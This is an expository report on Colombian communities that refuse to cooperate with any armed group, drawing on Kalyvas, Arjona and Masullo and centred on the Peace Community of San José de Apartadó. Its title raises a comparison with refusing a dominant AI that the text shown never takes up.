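# Communities that refuse to cooperate with any armed group, and whether people could refuse a dominant AI

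## What armed groups need from civilians and what it means to refuse them all

Civilian noncooperation is the organised refusal of people in a war zone to help the armed organisations fighting around them. In its most demanding form, a village refuses every armed actor, a term that covers rebels, the militias that fight them, and the state's own army and police. The villagers stay where they are, carry no weapons, and give no armed actor information, food or recruits. Communities in the Philippines, Mozambique and several other countries have tried some version of this, but most of the detailed evidence comes from Colombia. In Samaniego, a municipality in the country's south-west, residents opposed guerrillas, paramilitaries and state forces alike. According to Hallward, Masullo and Mouly (2017), they protested openly against kidnappings and refused to give armed groups food, shelter or intelligence.

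### What an armed actor wants from a village

Colombia's war, like most civil wars with guerrillas, is an irregular war, with no front lines and many fighters hiding among civilians. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas divides the territory in such a war into three kinds of zone ("A Theory of Irregular War I", in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, 2006). In some areas, government troops and officials move safely day and night. In others, the insurgents keep them out altogether. The contested areas lie between these, and both sides come and go there but neither rules.

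Combatants everywhere have trouble telling enemies from bystanders, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to any contact with insurgents. Insurgents have a version of this problem too, because their neighbours can turn them in. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal in its own ranks than to German action.

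Villagers usually know who is who, so information is the first thing an armed group wants from them. It also wants their silence, and Kalyvas treats not betraying the group to its enemy as the minimum that any armed actor asks. A few people can supply the information, and the Vietcong were content with one or two secret informers in a government-held hamlet, but silence is worth little unless everyone keeps it.

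Armed groups also need food, shelter, money, labour, and young people to carry guns. Finally, they need civilians to obey their rules. *Civilian Resistance to Rebel Governance* (Arjona, 2014) describes Colombian communities where guerrillas and paramilitaries forbade theft, put villagers to work on the roads and told people whom to vote for. Some commanders also had rules about the length of men's hair.

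Armed groups do not expect all of this from everyone. Kalyvas describes them as seeking active help from a dedicated few and passive but exclusive help from the rest. A group would rather have a village that gives it even a little help and its rival none than one that stays neutral or helps both sides.

Arjona lists four things that villagers can do in reply: support the group voluntarily, obey it passively, oppose it, or flee. Juan Masullo's *The Power of Staying Put* (2015) distinguishes support from obedience by whether the villager was ordered to act. A farmer who hands over a hen because a commander demanded one is obeying, while one who walks to the camp unasked to report an army patrol is supporting the group. Committed supporters are few. Kalyvas cites estimates of around 5 percent of the population in most wars, though Elisabeth Wood found about a third in the parts of El Salvador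 she studied. The rest are not all naturally neutral. The political scientist Shane Joshua Barter warns that scholars too often picture civilians as impartial peacemakers, when they are as likely to strengthen armed groups as to resist them.

### Why refusing everyone is puzzling

Researchers who study civil war generally expect people to collaborate with whoever controls the area. Kalyvas argues in the book's next chapter, *A Theory of Irregular War II* (online 2012), that military resources generally matter more than a population's pre-war sympathies in deciding who gains control of a place, and that control then has a decisive effect on whom the people there help. In his account, most people have weak political preferences and want to survive. A group that holds a village can protect those who help it and find those who help the enemy. If it punishes only the second group, complying becomes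 the safe course, whatever people privately think. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) describes Kalyvas's book as arguably one of the two most influential contributions to conflict studies in recent decades, so his theory is the baseline for comparison when a village behaves differently.

Kalyvas uses an example from an American officer's memoir of Vietnam to show how much behaviour can differ from belief. A rice farmer in Hiep Hoa could attend a communist rally at midnight, pretending to be an outraged peasant while a propaganda cadre watched, then vote in a government election the next morning, watched by the hamlet chief. The Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported a turnout above 95 percent and near-unanimous support for the anti-communist candidates.

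As the theory predicts, that farmer gave each side what it asked for while it was watching. Refusing both sides looks much riskier. A villager who helps the stronger side has at least one protector, and a villager who helps both may hope that each will spare him. Someone who refuses both has no protector, and each side may suspect him of working for the other. Kalyvas classes noncompliance as the mildest form of defection, well short of informing or switching sides. But he adds that armed actors often take it for help to the enemy, and that unpunished noncompliance can set off something worse.

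Arjona calls open opposition to an armed group's rule a classic collective action problem. If a village wins some independence from the group, everyone who lives there benefits, including those who stayed quiet, but the danger falls on whoever speaks out first. Armed groups make the problem worse by targeting potential organisers early.

Refusal is less puzzling where control is in dispute. When two groups fight over a village, obeying one invites punishment from the other, so obedience no longer keeps people safe. In his doctoral thesis on Colombia, *A theory of civilian noncooperation with armed groups* (Masullo Jimenez 2017), Juan Masullo found that people came to want noncooperation where territorial control was shifting, where violence against civilians had recently jumped, and where they believed they would be targets whatever they did. This broadly fits Kalyvas's logic and explains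 why people might stop seeing obedience as the safe choice. It does not explain how unarmed people then stay united against several armed organisations at once, and Masullo is clear that wanting noncooperation is not enough to produce a campaign.

### The war in Colombia

The Colombian war began in the 1960s, when peasant self-defence groups left over from an earlier civil war, La Violencia, launched the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla movement that became the largest of several rebel organisations. From the mid-1970s the guerrillas expanded rapidly, using money from drugs, kidnapping and extortion. Regional elites and drug traffickers responded by sponsoring paramilitary groups, private right-wing armies that set out to destroy the guerrillas and anyone they took for a sympathiser. The national army failed to fight the paramilitaries and often cooperated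 with them. All sides spread into new territory in the 1990s, and many rural communities faced the FARC, a paramilitary group and the army within a few years or even a few weeks.

The main paramilitary federation, the United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia, negotiated its demobilisation with the government from 2003, and more than 30,000 of its members had laid down their arms by 2008. The government and the FARC began talks in 2012 and reached a peace accord in 2016, after which the FARC disarmed and became a political party. But the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group also founded in the 1960s, stayed outside the accord. Former FARC commanders who rejected the accord, or who signed it and later took up arms again, lead several dissident factions. The Gaitanista Army, which the government long called the Clan del Golfo, grew out of the remains of the paramilitaries. These groups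 fight the army and one another, largely over cocaine routes, illegal mines and the communities that live beside them.

Accounts of this war often mention the *junta de acción comunal*, or junta, the elected council of a village or urban neighbourhood. It is unrelated to the military juntas of Latin American history. Colombian law has provided for these councils since 1958. Residents who join elect a president and other officers. The junta organises common work such as mending a road or building a schoolroom, helps to settle small disputes, and deals with the mayor on the village's behalf. Many villages already had a junta when the first armed group arrived.

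### What counts as noncooperation

Masullo (2020), in *Civilian Contention in Civil War*, defines noncooperation as the refusal to cooperate, directly or indirectly, with armed organisations, and limits the term to organised campaigns in which people act together over time. Masullo (2021), *Refusing to Cooperate with Armed Groups*, argues for building on this one concept because researchers had been using "autonomy", "resistance", "resilience" and "voice" for overlapping things, although these words differ in meaning when applied to an actual village.

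Neutrality means not helping one side against another, whatever one's opinions. A peasant may prefer the guerrillas' programme to the paramilitaries' and still help neither. Neutrality and noncooperation often go together, but each can occur without the other. The farmer of Hiep Hoa was neutral in a sense, because he served both sides. A village that refuses the only armed group in its valley practises noncooperation, but has no sides to be neutral between. The communities most relevant to this report are neutral because they refuse every armed group.

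Civilian autonomy is a community's ability to run its own affairs and keep its distance from all armed actors during a war. A community may gain it through refusal, bargaining or remoteness. Self-protection is the broadest of these terms and covers anything civilians themselves do to reduce violence against them, such as hiding in the forest at night or paying a bribe at a roadblock. Masullo Jimenez treats noncooperation as one strategy of self-protection among others.

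Flight is the most common alternative. It deprives an armed group of people to tax and recruit, and Masullo acknowledges that an organised mass resettlement can itself be a form of noncooperation. But a family that quietly leaves for the city ends its relationship with the group instead of changing the terms. In parts of north-western Colombia, paramilitaries wanted the land empty, so leaving served their purpose.

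Hidden everyday resistance, an idea from the political scientist James Scott, includes jokes, songs, foot-dragging and small acts of disobedience that the ruler never notices. People do these things nearly everywhere, mostly alone. Masullo doesn't count them as noncooperation because nobody organises or sustains them.

Armed self-defence is organised and sustained, and Masullo counts some of it as noncooperation. A narrower definition, limited to unarmed refusal, fits the Colombian cases better, because a village that arms itself against every intruder becomes another armed group that needs its own money, recruits and informers. Many of the 1980s self-defence groups around Puerto Boyacá, in central Colombia, later became paramilitary armies.

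### Degrees and forms of refusal

Two different classifications recur in the research. Arjona's is based on what people oppose. Partial resistance is opposition to particular acts or decisions of an armed group that rules a place, such as when a youngster breaks a curfew or a mother tells combatants to stop harassing her son. Full resistance is opposition to the group's rule itself, such as when a community disobeys all of the group's commands or tells it to leave.

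Arjona found partial resistance almost everywhere she looked, including places where people liked the guerrillas. In one FARC stronghold in Caquetá, in the south, the rebels had been killing young drug addicts. A local leader told the commanders that addicts were ill, like people with malaria, and that nobody should die for being ill. The FARC began to expel addicts instead of killing them. This resistance was partial because nobody involved questioned the FARC's right to decide. According to Arjona, partial resistance is so common because no ruler can watch everybody all the time, and because armed groups need some willing cooperation, which they are more likely to get if they let people complain. But a single person who openly rejected a group's rule could expect a harsh response, so full resistance, where it occurs at all, is nearly always collective.

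Masullo sorts noncooperation into three types by how openly a community refuses, from least to most confrontational. In oblique noncooperation, people disguise their refusal. High-school students in the town of San Carlos, in a campaign called Joppaz, broke the armed groups' curfew by holding evenings of board games and hot chocolate in the street. In pacted noncooperation, the community negotiates the terms of its refusal with the armed groups before declaring it, as the peasant association ATCC did from 1987. In unilateral noncooperation, the community announces its refusal without consulting the armed groups, as the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó did in 1997.

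Oblique and unilateral refusal in one scheme do not correspond to partial and full refusal in the other. Arjona's argument is about one armed group that controls a place and tries to govern it, while Masullo's three campaigns all began where one armed group was challenging another for control. A community can also reject a group's rule entirely while still giving it things, as one of Arjona's cases shows.

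### Hard cases

A village that pays a tax to every armed group that asks is not refusing as far as money goes, because payment under threat is obedience, which Masullo's scheme counts as a form of cooperation. Applied strictly, that rule would leave very few refusers. In a random sample of Colombian communities, Arjona found that where an armed group ruled, it collected some contribution in about 90 percent of cases if it confined itself to public order and taxes, and in 98 percent if it governed more broadly. It seems more sensible to judge the village by what it does with the things it can withhold. If the villagers pay because the fighters would otherwise take the money, but hold to a common rule against giving information, guides or recruits, they are practising noncooperation with an exception for money. If each household pays and informs as it sees fit, hoping to stay on good terms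 with everybody, the village is hedging, though from outside this can look much like noncooperation.

Selling rice to a fighter is still supplying him, although it seems more innocent because a shopkeeper who serves anyone with cash takes no side. The villagers of San José pledged to provide no goods of any kind to any armed group, so a sale breaks their pledge. Similarly, Arjona counts a merchant who shuts his shop to avoid serving a fighter as resisting. One sale does not cancel a whole village's refusal, provided that the neighbours treat it as a breach. If nobody minds, the village had no rule to begin with. Villages have a practical reason to be strict about sales. Masullo observes that noncooperation needs almost everyone to take part, because a single defector can get other people killed. A rival commander who hears about the rice cannot easily tell one careless shopkeeper from a supply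 line.

A village can negotiate with a commander and still refuse to cooperate, as communities do in the pacted type of refusal. Whether it is refusing depends on what it hands over. In the Medio Atrato region, near the Pacific coast, a community council went to the local FARC commander and explained its statutes, under which the community was neutral and no armed actor could enter the houses or the school. The council also asked the guerrillas not to have romances with local women. The FARC accepted.

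The people of a remote settlement in the Nudo de Paramillo, a mountain area in northern Colombia, owned a large cooperative and would not let the FARC run it. After an exchange of threats and insults, the FARC commander agreed to leave the cooperative alone. Arjona presents this as full resistance, which fits her definition because the villagers rejected the FARC's claim to govern them. But in the same conversation they offered the commander information if he needed it. The FARC also continued to require some contributions, and any help to the army would have ended the deal. By Masullo's definition, the villagers were cooperating exclusively with the FARC. They had won a good deal of autonomy without refusing to cooperate, and the army could reasonably have regarded the settlement as a FARC village.

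The most contentious case is a village that bars its own state's army. A government can fairly object that it is not just another armed group, because citizens owe it obedience and it owes them protection, which it cannot give from outside the village. In the 1990s Álvaro Uribe Vélez, then governor of the department of Antioquia and later president, proposed what he called "active neutrality", under which communities would refuse the guerrillas and paramilitaries but cooperate with state forces. The villagers of San José rejected it. On the definitions used here, they were right that it was not neutrality, because it meant helping one of the parties to the war. They also had a practical reason to refuse, since the army often worked with the paramilitaries and help given to soldiers could reach the men who were killing villagers. A garrison also attracts attacks. The FARC attacked the indigenous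 town of Toribío, in the south-west, partly to keep the police out, and when soldiers later refused to leave the community's territory, at least a thousand residents gathered to physically remove them. Barring soldiers need not mean rejecting the state altogether, as Toribío had an elected mayor throughout.

A stronger version of the government's objection, which does not depend on anyone's duties, is that equal silence towards all sides does not harm them equally. Kalyvas quotes the journalist Neil Sheehan on the northern Mekong Delta, where many peasants kept quiet, some out of sympathy for the guerrillas and some out of fear of them. Their reasons made no practical difference, because the Saigon government needed the peasants' help to find the guerrillas, while the guerrillas needed only their silence. An officer who accuses a silent village of helping the insurgents may therefore be right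 about the effect, even if the villagers do not intend it.

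## Declared neutrality in the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó

San José de Apartadó is a rural district of 32 hamlets in Urabá, a banana-growing region in north-west Colombia. A single road climbs from the city of Apartadó to the district's main village, also called San José, at the edge of the Abibe mountains. Guerrillas used these mountains as a rear base and smugglers moved drugs and weapons through them, which made the village valuable to armed groups. The FARC ruled it through the 1980s. According to Masullo, residents remember those years as fairly peaceful and say the peace ended in 1996, when the paramilitaries arrived permanently.

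That year about 800 peasants marched to Apartadó and camped in its sports arena to demand protection. They went home after talks with a government commission, and assassins then killed some of their leaders. People with money or relatives elsewhere began to leave. Many of those who stayed told Masullo that they had nowhere to go, or that they would have starved if they had left their land. The bishop of Apartadó had proposed that villagers declare themselves neutral. The remaining residents met in the church and the health centre to work out what neutrality would mean, and soldiers tried to come in and listen.

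The founders signed their declaration on 23 March 1997 in the middle of the village, in front of clergy, Colombian human rights workers and members of the Dutch parliament. They had not asked any armed group to agree to it, so their refusal was unilateral in Masullo's terms. The website Por la Tierra counts about 300 founding families, while Masullo writes of some 1,500 people who chose to organise.

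The Colombian scholar María Teresa Uribe (2004), in *Emancipación social en un contexto de guerra prolongada*, describes the declaration as a public pact not to get involved with armed actors, including those of the state. The villagers made this pact with one another and announced it to the armed groups, who promised nothing in return. Eduar Lanchero, a lay worker from a church organisation in Bogotá who became a member, later called the founders naive for believing that armed groups would respect them if they were neutral. He said this in *Principios* (Lanchero Jiménez, 2020), a talk from about 2010 that the community published after his death.

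Five days after the signing, soldiers and paramilitaries began to sweep the outlying hamlets. They gave people a few days to leave, then killed those they met on the paths, while aircraft bombed and strafed. This is the community's own account, printed in Cinep's *Panorama de derechos humanos y violencia política en Colombia* (2005). Cinep, a research centre in Bogotá, had advised the villagers from the start, so it is not a neutral source. When the survivors came down to San José, they found three families living there. Most of the signatories had fled to Apartadó or Medellín. About 500 people stayed, moved into the empty houses and began building the community they had declared.

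### What members promise

Membership is individual and voluntary. Under the internal rules of July 1997, applicants spend a month attending four workshops on the declaration and what it requires. Anyone over 12 who still wants to join signs a document or leaves a fingerprint, and the council gives them a membership card. Parents are responsible for younger children. Members can leave at any time if they tell the council and return the card.

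Article 3 of the declaration contains the main promises. Members may not own or carry weapons, ammunition or explosives, or give logistical support to any party to the war. They must take part in communal work and oppose injustice and impunity, which in practice has meant recording and denouncing every attack. They also may not ask an armed group to settle a personal or family quarrel. A farmer who gets a guerrilla commander to recover a debt has treated him as a judge and has probably told him something about the neighbours.

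Members also may not pass on information, and the community applies this rule strictly. Lanchero Jiménez told members that anyone who came back with gossip about the armed groups could not remain. He argued that such a person should not have been near fighters at all, and that gossip in a war gets people hurt.

The community also bans alcohol and coca, the plant from which cocaine is made. Lanchero Jiménez traced the alcohol ban to a party in 1998 at which one member killed another, although the written rules of July 1997 already include it. He also observed that paramilitaries would stop food from reaching a village but let through any amount of liquor. A leader told Masullo that sober people are less likely to accidentally reveal something to a fighter. The community expelled people in the hamlet of El Guineo who had grown coca and lied about it.

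Flags and signboards with the community's emblem, a red circle on a white background, mark the edges of the places where members live. The declaration also covers the members' fields and their sources of water and power. Nobody may bring weapons in, and outsiders who want to pass through are supposed to speak to the council first. By 2014 the community was present in at least 11 of the district's 32 hamlets, usually alongside neighbours who had never joined.

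An elected Internal Council of eight runs the community's daily affairs. Work groups and hamlets discuss what makes a good council member and propose candidates. Everyone then votes, and the eight with the most votes serve if they are willing. Elections were originally held every six months and later once a year. In the December 1997 version of the declaration, seven council members vote on decisions and the eighth, a kind of auditor, may only speak. Five votes are enough to decide. The council meets weekly and takes larger questions to the whole membership. A delegate from the diocese and one from a non-governmental organisation may advise the council but not vote.

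The community has no guards or jail, so its heaviest penalty is expulsion. Anyone who breaks an Article 3 promise is expelled immediately. For other offences, the council calls the person in to talk after the first and second, and expels them after the third. A council member who breaks the rules also loses their seat immediately.

Expelling a member is easy, but it can be dangerous. Lanchero Jiménez recalled a man whom the community expelled for hitting a woman. The man told the guerrillas invented stories that made them ready to kill community members. An expelled member knows who the leaders are and where they sleep, and no longer has any reason to keep quiet.

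### Food and communal work

From March to December 1997, paramilitaries held a roadblock on the only road between San José and Apartadó. They stopped food from reaching San José and took people off vehicles. Those people were later found dead. The paramilitaries did the same for four months in 2002 and for ten months in 2004.

In the first weeks, according to Cinep, the whole community ate from a single pot, women and children first and men last. When aid arrived, the members named a coordinator for each hamlet and cooked in several places. Farmers who slipped out alone to fetch crops still in the abandoned hamlets often died on the paths, so the villagers went out in groups of 100 or 200 in the morning and came back together in the evening. Missionaries walked with the first groups, and the International Red Cross joined later. On these trips, the guerrillas accused the villagers of siding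 with the paramilitaries, and the paramilitaries and soldiers accused them of being guerrillas. The villagers answered that nobody would be taken away and that the fighters would have to kill them all.

Working together provided food and made it hard for an armed group to target people one at a time. About 330 people brought in the first communal maize harvest, shared it out, and sold what was left to buy food and tools.

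The guerrillas nearly ended the communal work. On 6 October 1997 the FARC killed Ramiro Correa, a council member who had helped think it up, along with Fernando Aguirre and Fernando Espinosa. Lanchero Jiménez remembered that when the community called the next work day, nobody came out. They tried again the day after, and about four people gathered in the chapel. A group of ten then began mending the street, while others laughed at them.

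Small work groups grew out of this and became the community's basic unit. In December 1997 and January 1998, ten groups of five to eight people planted beans, cassava and maize and rebuilt houses so that families could return to the hamlet of La Unión. By 2005 there were more than 55 groups. The community has since bought land that its members own in common, and it set up its own school after the state's teachers left. For several years it exported baby bananas to Germany, and when Masullo wrote in 2015 it was selling organic cacao to Lush, a British cosmetics company. Members need this income because they refuse to work as day labourers for landowners with links to armed groups. But it has also made them a target for paramilitaries, who have several times stolen the takings from communal sales.

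### What refusal cost

Masullo cites several counts of the dead. Javier Giraldo, a Jesuit priest who has supported the community since its founding, recorded 47 members killed in the first nine months. Amnesty International counted at least 170 killed or disappeared in the first ten years, and Peace Brigades International, which sends foreign volunteers to accompany threatened people, counted 210 by the fifteenth anniversary. Sur's *En San José de Apartadó la historia empieza a repetirse* later reported more than 300.

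Most of these figures come from the community's supporters, and they don't all measure the same thing; Amnesty's, for example, includes people who disappeared. At a march in 2014, members carried a coffin bearing the names of more than 260 people they had lost to the war. Even the lowest count is very high for such a small place. Forty-seven deaths among the roughly 500 people who stayed would be almost one in ten within a year, although some of the dead may have been signatories who never settled in the village.

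Armed groups targeted the community's leaders. By about 2010, according to Lanchero Jiménez, 14 council members and more than 24 coordinators had died. At La Unión in July 2000, paramilitaries and soldiers used informers to pick six leaders out of a crowd. One of them, Rigo, had been at a house some distance away and could have run. He walked down to join the others and died standing, after refusing an order to lie on the ground.

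Cinep attributed 130 of 150 killings between March 1997 and October 2005 to the paramilitaries and the army. The guerrillas killed far fewer, but their killings matter to the later argument about whose side the community was on. In November 2025 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court Colombia set up under the 2016 accord to judge crimes of the war, issued an order covering the murders of October 1997, for which a former FARC commander had admitted responsibility. The order put the number of dead at two and repeated the FARC's excuse that the victims had attacked peasants who didn't belong to the community. The Peace Community of San José de Apartadó's *Threats and Controls Dressed Up as Peace Dialogs* (2026) rejects both points, stating that three men died and that nobody has ever had to join the community.

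The best-known attack came on 21 February 2005, when soldiers and paramilitaries killed eight people, three of them children, in the hamlets of Mulatos and La Resbalosa. They killed Luis Eduardo Guerra, a founder who had been negotiating with the government over protection for the community, along with his family. They also killed Alfonso Tuberquia, a local leader, along with his wife, his children and a farm worker. An army captain later pleaded guilty to his part in the massacre and went to prison.

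Shortly before his death, Guerra argued with Lanchero about what would happen if the armed groups pressed harder. Lanchero expected everyone in the district to resist, since they all knew the community's principles and seemed to agree with them. Guerra thought only a small group of committed members would resist. Lanchero later said Guerra had been right.

### Can citizens be neutral towards their own army?

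On 20 March 2005, a month after the massacre, President Álvaro Uribe set out the government's case in a speech at an army base near Apartadó. According to Masullo, Uribe accepted that peace communities had a right to exist but said they could not obstruct justice, reject the armed forces, ban the sale of lawful goods or restrict residents' freedom. He acknowledged that there were good people in San José but said residents had accused some of its leaders and sponsors of helping the FARC and using the community to protect the guerrillas.

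The government then sent police into the village to open a permanent post. Members protested and petitioned, and when that failed they left. They moved to a nearby cattle pasture that the community owned, which had one building on it, and named the new settlement San Josesito. It rained constantly, and nearly everyone caught malaria. Masullo treats the move as a deliberate tactic because it kept members on their land without making them live beside a police station.

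Uribe's strongest complaint concerns residents who had never joined the Peace Community. San José was an ordinary public village with a road through it. Cinep's volume describes non-members who kept selling alcohol despite the ban, and members who marched through the streets to demand that they stop. The members' promise bound only themselves, and it gave them no obvious right to decide what a neighbour could sell, or whether a police officer could stand in the square when the neighbour wanted one there. This objection became much weaker after 2005, when the members moved to their own farm.

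The charge of obstructing justice is weaker, because the members stopped cooperating with the courts after trying to work with them. After the massacre at La Unión in 2000, the community asked for a special commission of inquiry and gave it more than 100 statements. According to Cinep, almost three years of this process produced nothing against any soldier. In November 2003 a formal complaint listed more than 300 crimes, but the attorney general opened no investigation.

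The accusation of sympathy for the guerrillas is harder to settle because it mixes past conduct with present conduct. Many people in the district had obeyed or helped the FARC when it ruled there, and some had joined it. Lanchero Jiménez spoke openly of a man once close to the guerrillas who joined the community in 1998 and wrote its anthem. But a promise of neutrality concerns what people do after they make it. The FARC murdered members of the community in 1997 and accused others of being paramilitaries, which it would hardly have done if the community had been working for it. A few members could still have passed information to the FARC without the council's knowledge, and the rules on gossip and expulsion suggest that the leaders worried about this.

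Lanchero Jiménez also answered the claim that soldiers and police may go anywhere in the country. He suggested trying to walk into a guerrilla commander's tent or a general's office to see whether they let you stay. Armed men kept places for themselves, and the community was asking for a few small places of its own. The comparison is a little unfair to the state, since a general's office belongs to the public that pays for it, but it shows how limited the demand was. Members asked the army to stay out of their homes, fields and meeting places, where its presence could get them killed, but they never asked it to leave Urabá.

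The courts gave the community substantial support but did not rule that it could keep the state out. Masullo, relying on earlier researchers, reports that a 1997 ruling in the inter-American human rights system recognised that armed forces in the village exposed residents to retaliation by other groups. The Comunidad de Paz de San José de Apartadó's *La paz que se busca ¿será la paz de los sepulcros?* (2024) reproduces an order from the inter-American authorities requiring Colombia to protect the life and safety of every member and to make every effort to agree the measures with them. Colombia's Constitutional Court backed protection for the community in 2003, 2004 and 2007. In 2012 it ordered the government to retract Uribe's accusations, and his successor, Juan Manuel Santos, retracted them and apologised the following year.

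An order that the state agree on protection with the community gives residents a say in where police are stationed. It also rests on the state's continuing duty to protect them, so it supports neither Uribe's position nor a complete ban on state forces.

After 2005 the community went beyond neutrality and broke with the state, a decision members call the *ruptura*. They were responding to the government, which Lanchero Jiménez said had cut off health care and schooling at San Josesito to force the community to give in. Members accept nothing from the state. Those who take government compensation for a murdered relative have to leave, and the leaders even refused to help a state-backed centre document the history of the war.

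Treating soldiers and guerrillas alike is neutral, but turning down a state pension or a historian's questions is a protest against the state alone, because the FARC had no pensions or archives to refuse. The members had ample reason to protest, but these refusals would make it easier for an officer who already suspected them to believe that they had chosen a side, even though the refusals gave the guerrillas nothing they could use.

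The break with the state is not total either. Outsiders have occupied part of El Palmar, a community farm in La Unión, and the members have asked the local police inspector to act against them. If the occupiers refuse to leave, someone with the power to use force would have to remove them. The members could argue that the state owes them this as citizens, and that police can evict a trespasser without setting up a post among their houses. That seems reasonable, but it is a narrower position than accepting nothing from the state.

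### The community in 2025 and 2026

The Gaitanista Army, the paramilitaries' successor, now dominates the area around San José. Members of the Peace Community still call its fighters paramilitaries. According to the community, these fighters murdered two of its members, Nalleli Sepúlveda and Edinson David, on 19 March 2024. Two years later, community members knew of no serious progress in finding the killers.

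On 5 June 2025 the state apologised publicly to the community at a ceremony with President Gustavo Petro. Sur's *Presidente Petro admitió que el acto de perdón a comunidad de paz* (2025) reports that Petro called the event somewhat hypocritical, because the heads of the army, Congress and the courts were absent and the whole state ought to be asking for forgiveness. The state's tone has changed since 2005. *Masacre San José de Apartadó* (2026), a text commemorating the massacre by the Unidad para las Víctimas, the government agency for victims of the war, honours the peasants' nonviolent resistance to both the conflict and "systematic stigmatisation".

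The threats continued after the apology, according to a statement that the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó issued in March 2026. At a meeting in Mulatos in late October 2025, paramilitaries told residents that they were holding back only because their organisation was in peace talks with the government, and that otherwise the community's members would be the first to die. They named José Roviro López, a council member. In another hamlet they said that anyone who defended the community would become a target. A part-owner of El Palmar left the region with his son after similar threats.

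The same statement shows how closely the group controls the neighbours. In January 2026 it banned peasants across Urabá from slaughtering cattle or trading them for meat, and in some cases it required buyers and sellers to register their personal details. In February it summoned people from the hamlets around San José to compulsory meetings and fined some of them.

The community's long-running dispute with the state resurfaced on 9 March 2026, when police from the post in San José entered San Josesito, saying they wanted to stop peasants in the area from trading. Members told the officers that nobody in uniform was allowed there, but the officers ignored them. In July the community held its Peasant University, three days of exchanges with other rural movements about defending their land. PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies Peace Community of San José de Apartadó at Universidad Campesina*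 (2026) reports that volunteers from Peace Brigades International stayed with the members throughout.

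## Local institutions that people accept and obey

The founders of the Peace Community of San José wrote their rules in 1997, when paramilitaries were already killing people in the district. Other Colombian villages had working rules long before any armed group arrived. According to Arjona, these older rules largely determine how far an armed group can take over a village and whether its people can refuse.

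Arjona defines local institutions as the formal and informal rules that people in a community follow in dealing with one another. The rules may come from the state, a church, indigenous tradition, an association of settlers or a single charismatic leader. She considers institutions high-quality if most people think the rules are rightful and most people obey them, and low-quality if either condition fails. A village where everyone reveres the old customs but nobody follows them any more has low-quality institutions. So does a village where one ethnic group reliably enforces its rules on another that considers them unjust. Arjona expects people in either village to have trouble uniting against an armed group.

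### How good institutions restrain an armed group

In *Rebelocracy* (2016), Arjona assumes that an armed group wants to hold territory and draw money, recruits and contacts from it. Clear rules help because when everyone knows the hour of the curfew and which paths are closed, fighters can more easily spot someone who is helping the enemy. A group that expects to stay for years will also accept some limits on its own behaviour, because villagers obey more readily when they know what to expect. Unless somebody stops it, Arjona expects such a group to aim for rebelocracy, or broad rule that goes beyond public order and taxes.

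Villagers whose council settles quarrels fairly, and whose neighbours abide by its decisions, have something to defend when a commander announces that he will be deciding from now on. People whose rules are unfair or widely ignored may welcome the change. In the part of Caquetá where a local leader persuaded the FARC to stop killing drug addicts, most residents had migrated from different regions and shared few customs, and the state was largely absent. The FARC quickly took charge of politics, business and social life, and many people there supported it. Sympathy with an armed group's politics does not always make people willing to be ruled by it, however. The FARC's programme also appealed to the peasants of the Nudo de Paramillo, but they did not want guerrillas telling them what to do at their own meetings.

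People who want to resist still have to overcome the collective action problem, and good institutions also help them do that. People who have mended roads and settled boundary disputes together know who keeps promises. They have leaders they will follow and established ways of dealing with those who shirk. A divided village has trouble even agreeing on what to ask for. Arjona draws on a large body of research on collective action, including Elinor Ostrom's work on villagers who manage shared natural resources.

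The last premise is that a commander who expects the whole village to disobey him together, and to keep it up, is better off demanding less. He loses little by killing one defiant farmer, but killing a whole village would usually do him too much harm. The villagers may never have to actually disobey. They keep their own authorities and the commander gets order and some taxes, an arrangement called aliocracy.

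This works only if the commander has some idea of what the village would do. Shesterinina (2018), in *Book Review*, observes that the theory assumes he does, and asks how much resistance it takes to change a group's behaviour. Arjona's cases partly explain how a commander could know, since in several of them village leaders went to him and told him.

### Why settling disputes matters most

A village can go without a clinic or a paved road for years, but it needs someone to settle disputes over farm boundaries or crops damaged by a neighbour's cow. If nobody in the village can do this, people will go to whoever can enforce a decision. In her random sample of Colombian communities, Arjona found that armed groups ran their own justice system in 90 percent of the cases of rebelocracy, but provided or regulated public goods such as roads and schools in only 60 percent. People brought them disputes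 over land, animals, inheritances and marriages, and women asked fighters to make absent fathers support their children. In some villages people tried their own leaders first and turned to the armed group if that failed, while in others they went straight to a fighter or the commander.

A commander who judges disputes learns who owes money and who holds a grudge, and anyone who may need a favourable ruling next year has a reason to obey him now. Arjona, quoted by Shesterinina, adds that administering justice helps armed groups to centralise power and "build an aura of legitimacy". A village that trusts its own judges denies armed groups this opportunity. The Peace Community of San José forbade members to take personal quarrels to an armed group out of a similar concern, though such a ban will hold only if people have a better place to take them.

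### Where open resistance should appear

Arjona uses the quality of a community's institutions and the way an armed group rules it to predict whether people will oppose only particular acts of the group (partial resistance) or its rule itself (full resistance).

| Quality of institutions before the group arrived | Group keeps order and collects taxes (aliocracy) | Group rules broadly (rebelocracy) |
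| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Partial resistance | Partial resistance |
| High | Partial resistance | Full resistance |

Well-organised villagers put up with aliocracy because it leaves their own authorities in place, so open revolt would risk lives for little gain. Under rebelocracy they could lose those authorities, and they can fight to keep them. Villagers with poor institutions may plead, grumble or evade under either kind of rule, but Arjona doesn't expect them to challenge the group's right to govern.

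Full resistance is still rare, and she thinks this is because armed groups expect it. They learn that imposing broad rule on a well-run village leads to a damaging confrontation, so they usually settle for aliocracy there from the start. They attempt more when they misjudge the village, or when the territory is so valuable that they will accept a long and violent struggle for it.

This makes the theory hard to test. There might be hardly any protests to count in the villages with the best institutions, because commanders had left those villages alone. A sceptic could object that the theory then explains both protest and quiet, but it would be wrong if armed groups imposed broad rule on well-run villages as often as on badly run ones, or if divided villages without a working council regularly told armed groups to leave.

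### Evidence from a random sample

To find out how armed groups ruled, Arjona drew a random sample of Colombian municipalities and reconstructed the history of 38 communities in them. Many had dealt with more than one armed group, which gave her 106 community-group pairs, coded year by year. A second sample of 15 communities, which she chose for other reasons, provided more case studies but does not represent the country. Her book covers 74 communities, using surveys, interviews and workshops in which residents pieced together their local history.

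In the random sample, 29 percent of communities had high-quality institutions. Armed groups ruled through aliocracy in about 30 percent of cases and through rebelocracy in almost 50 percent. In the remaining 20 percent they set no rules for civilians, often because two or more groups were fighting each other.

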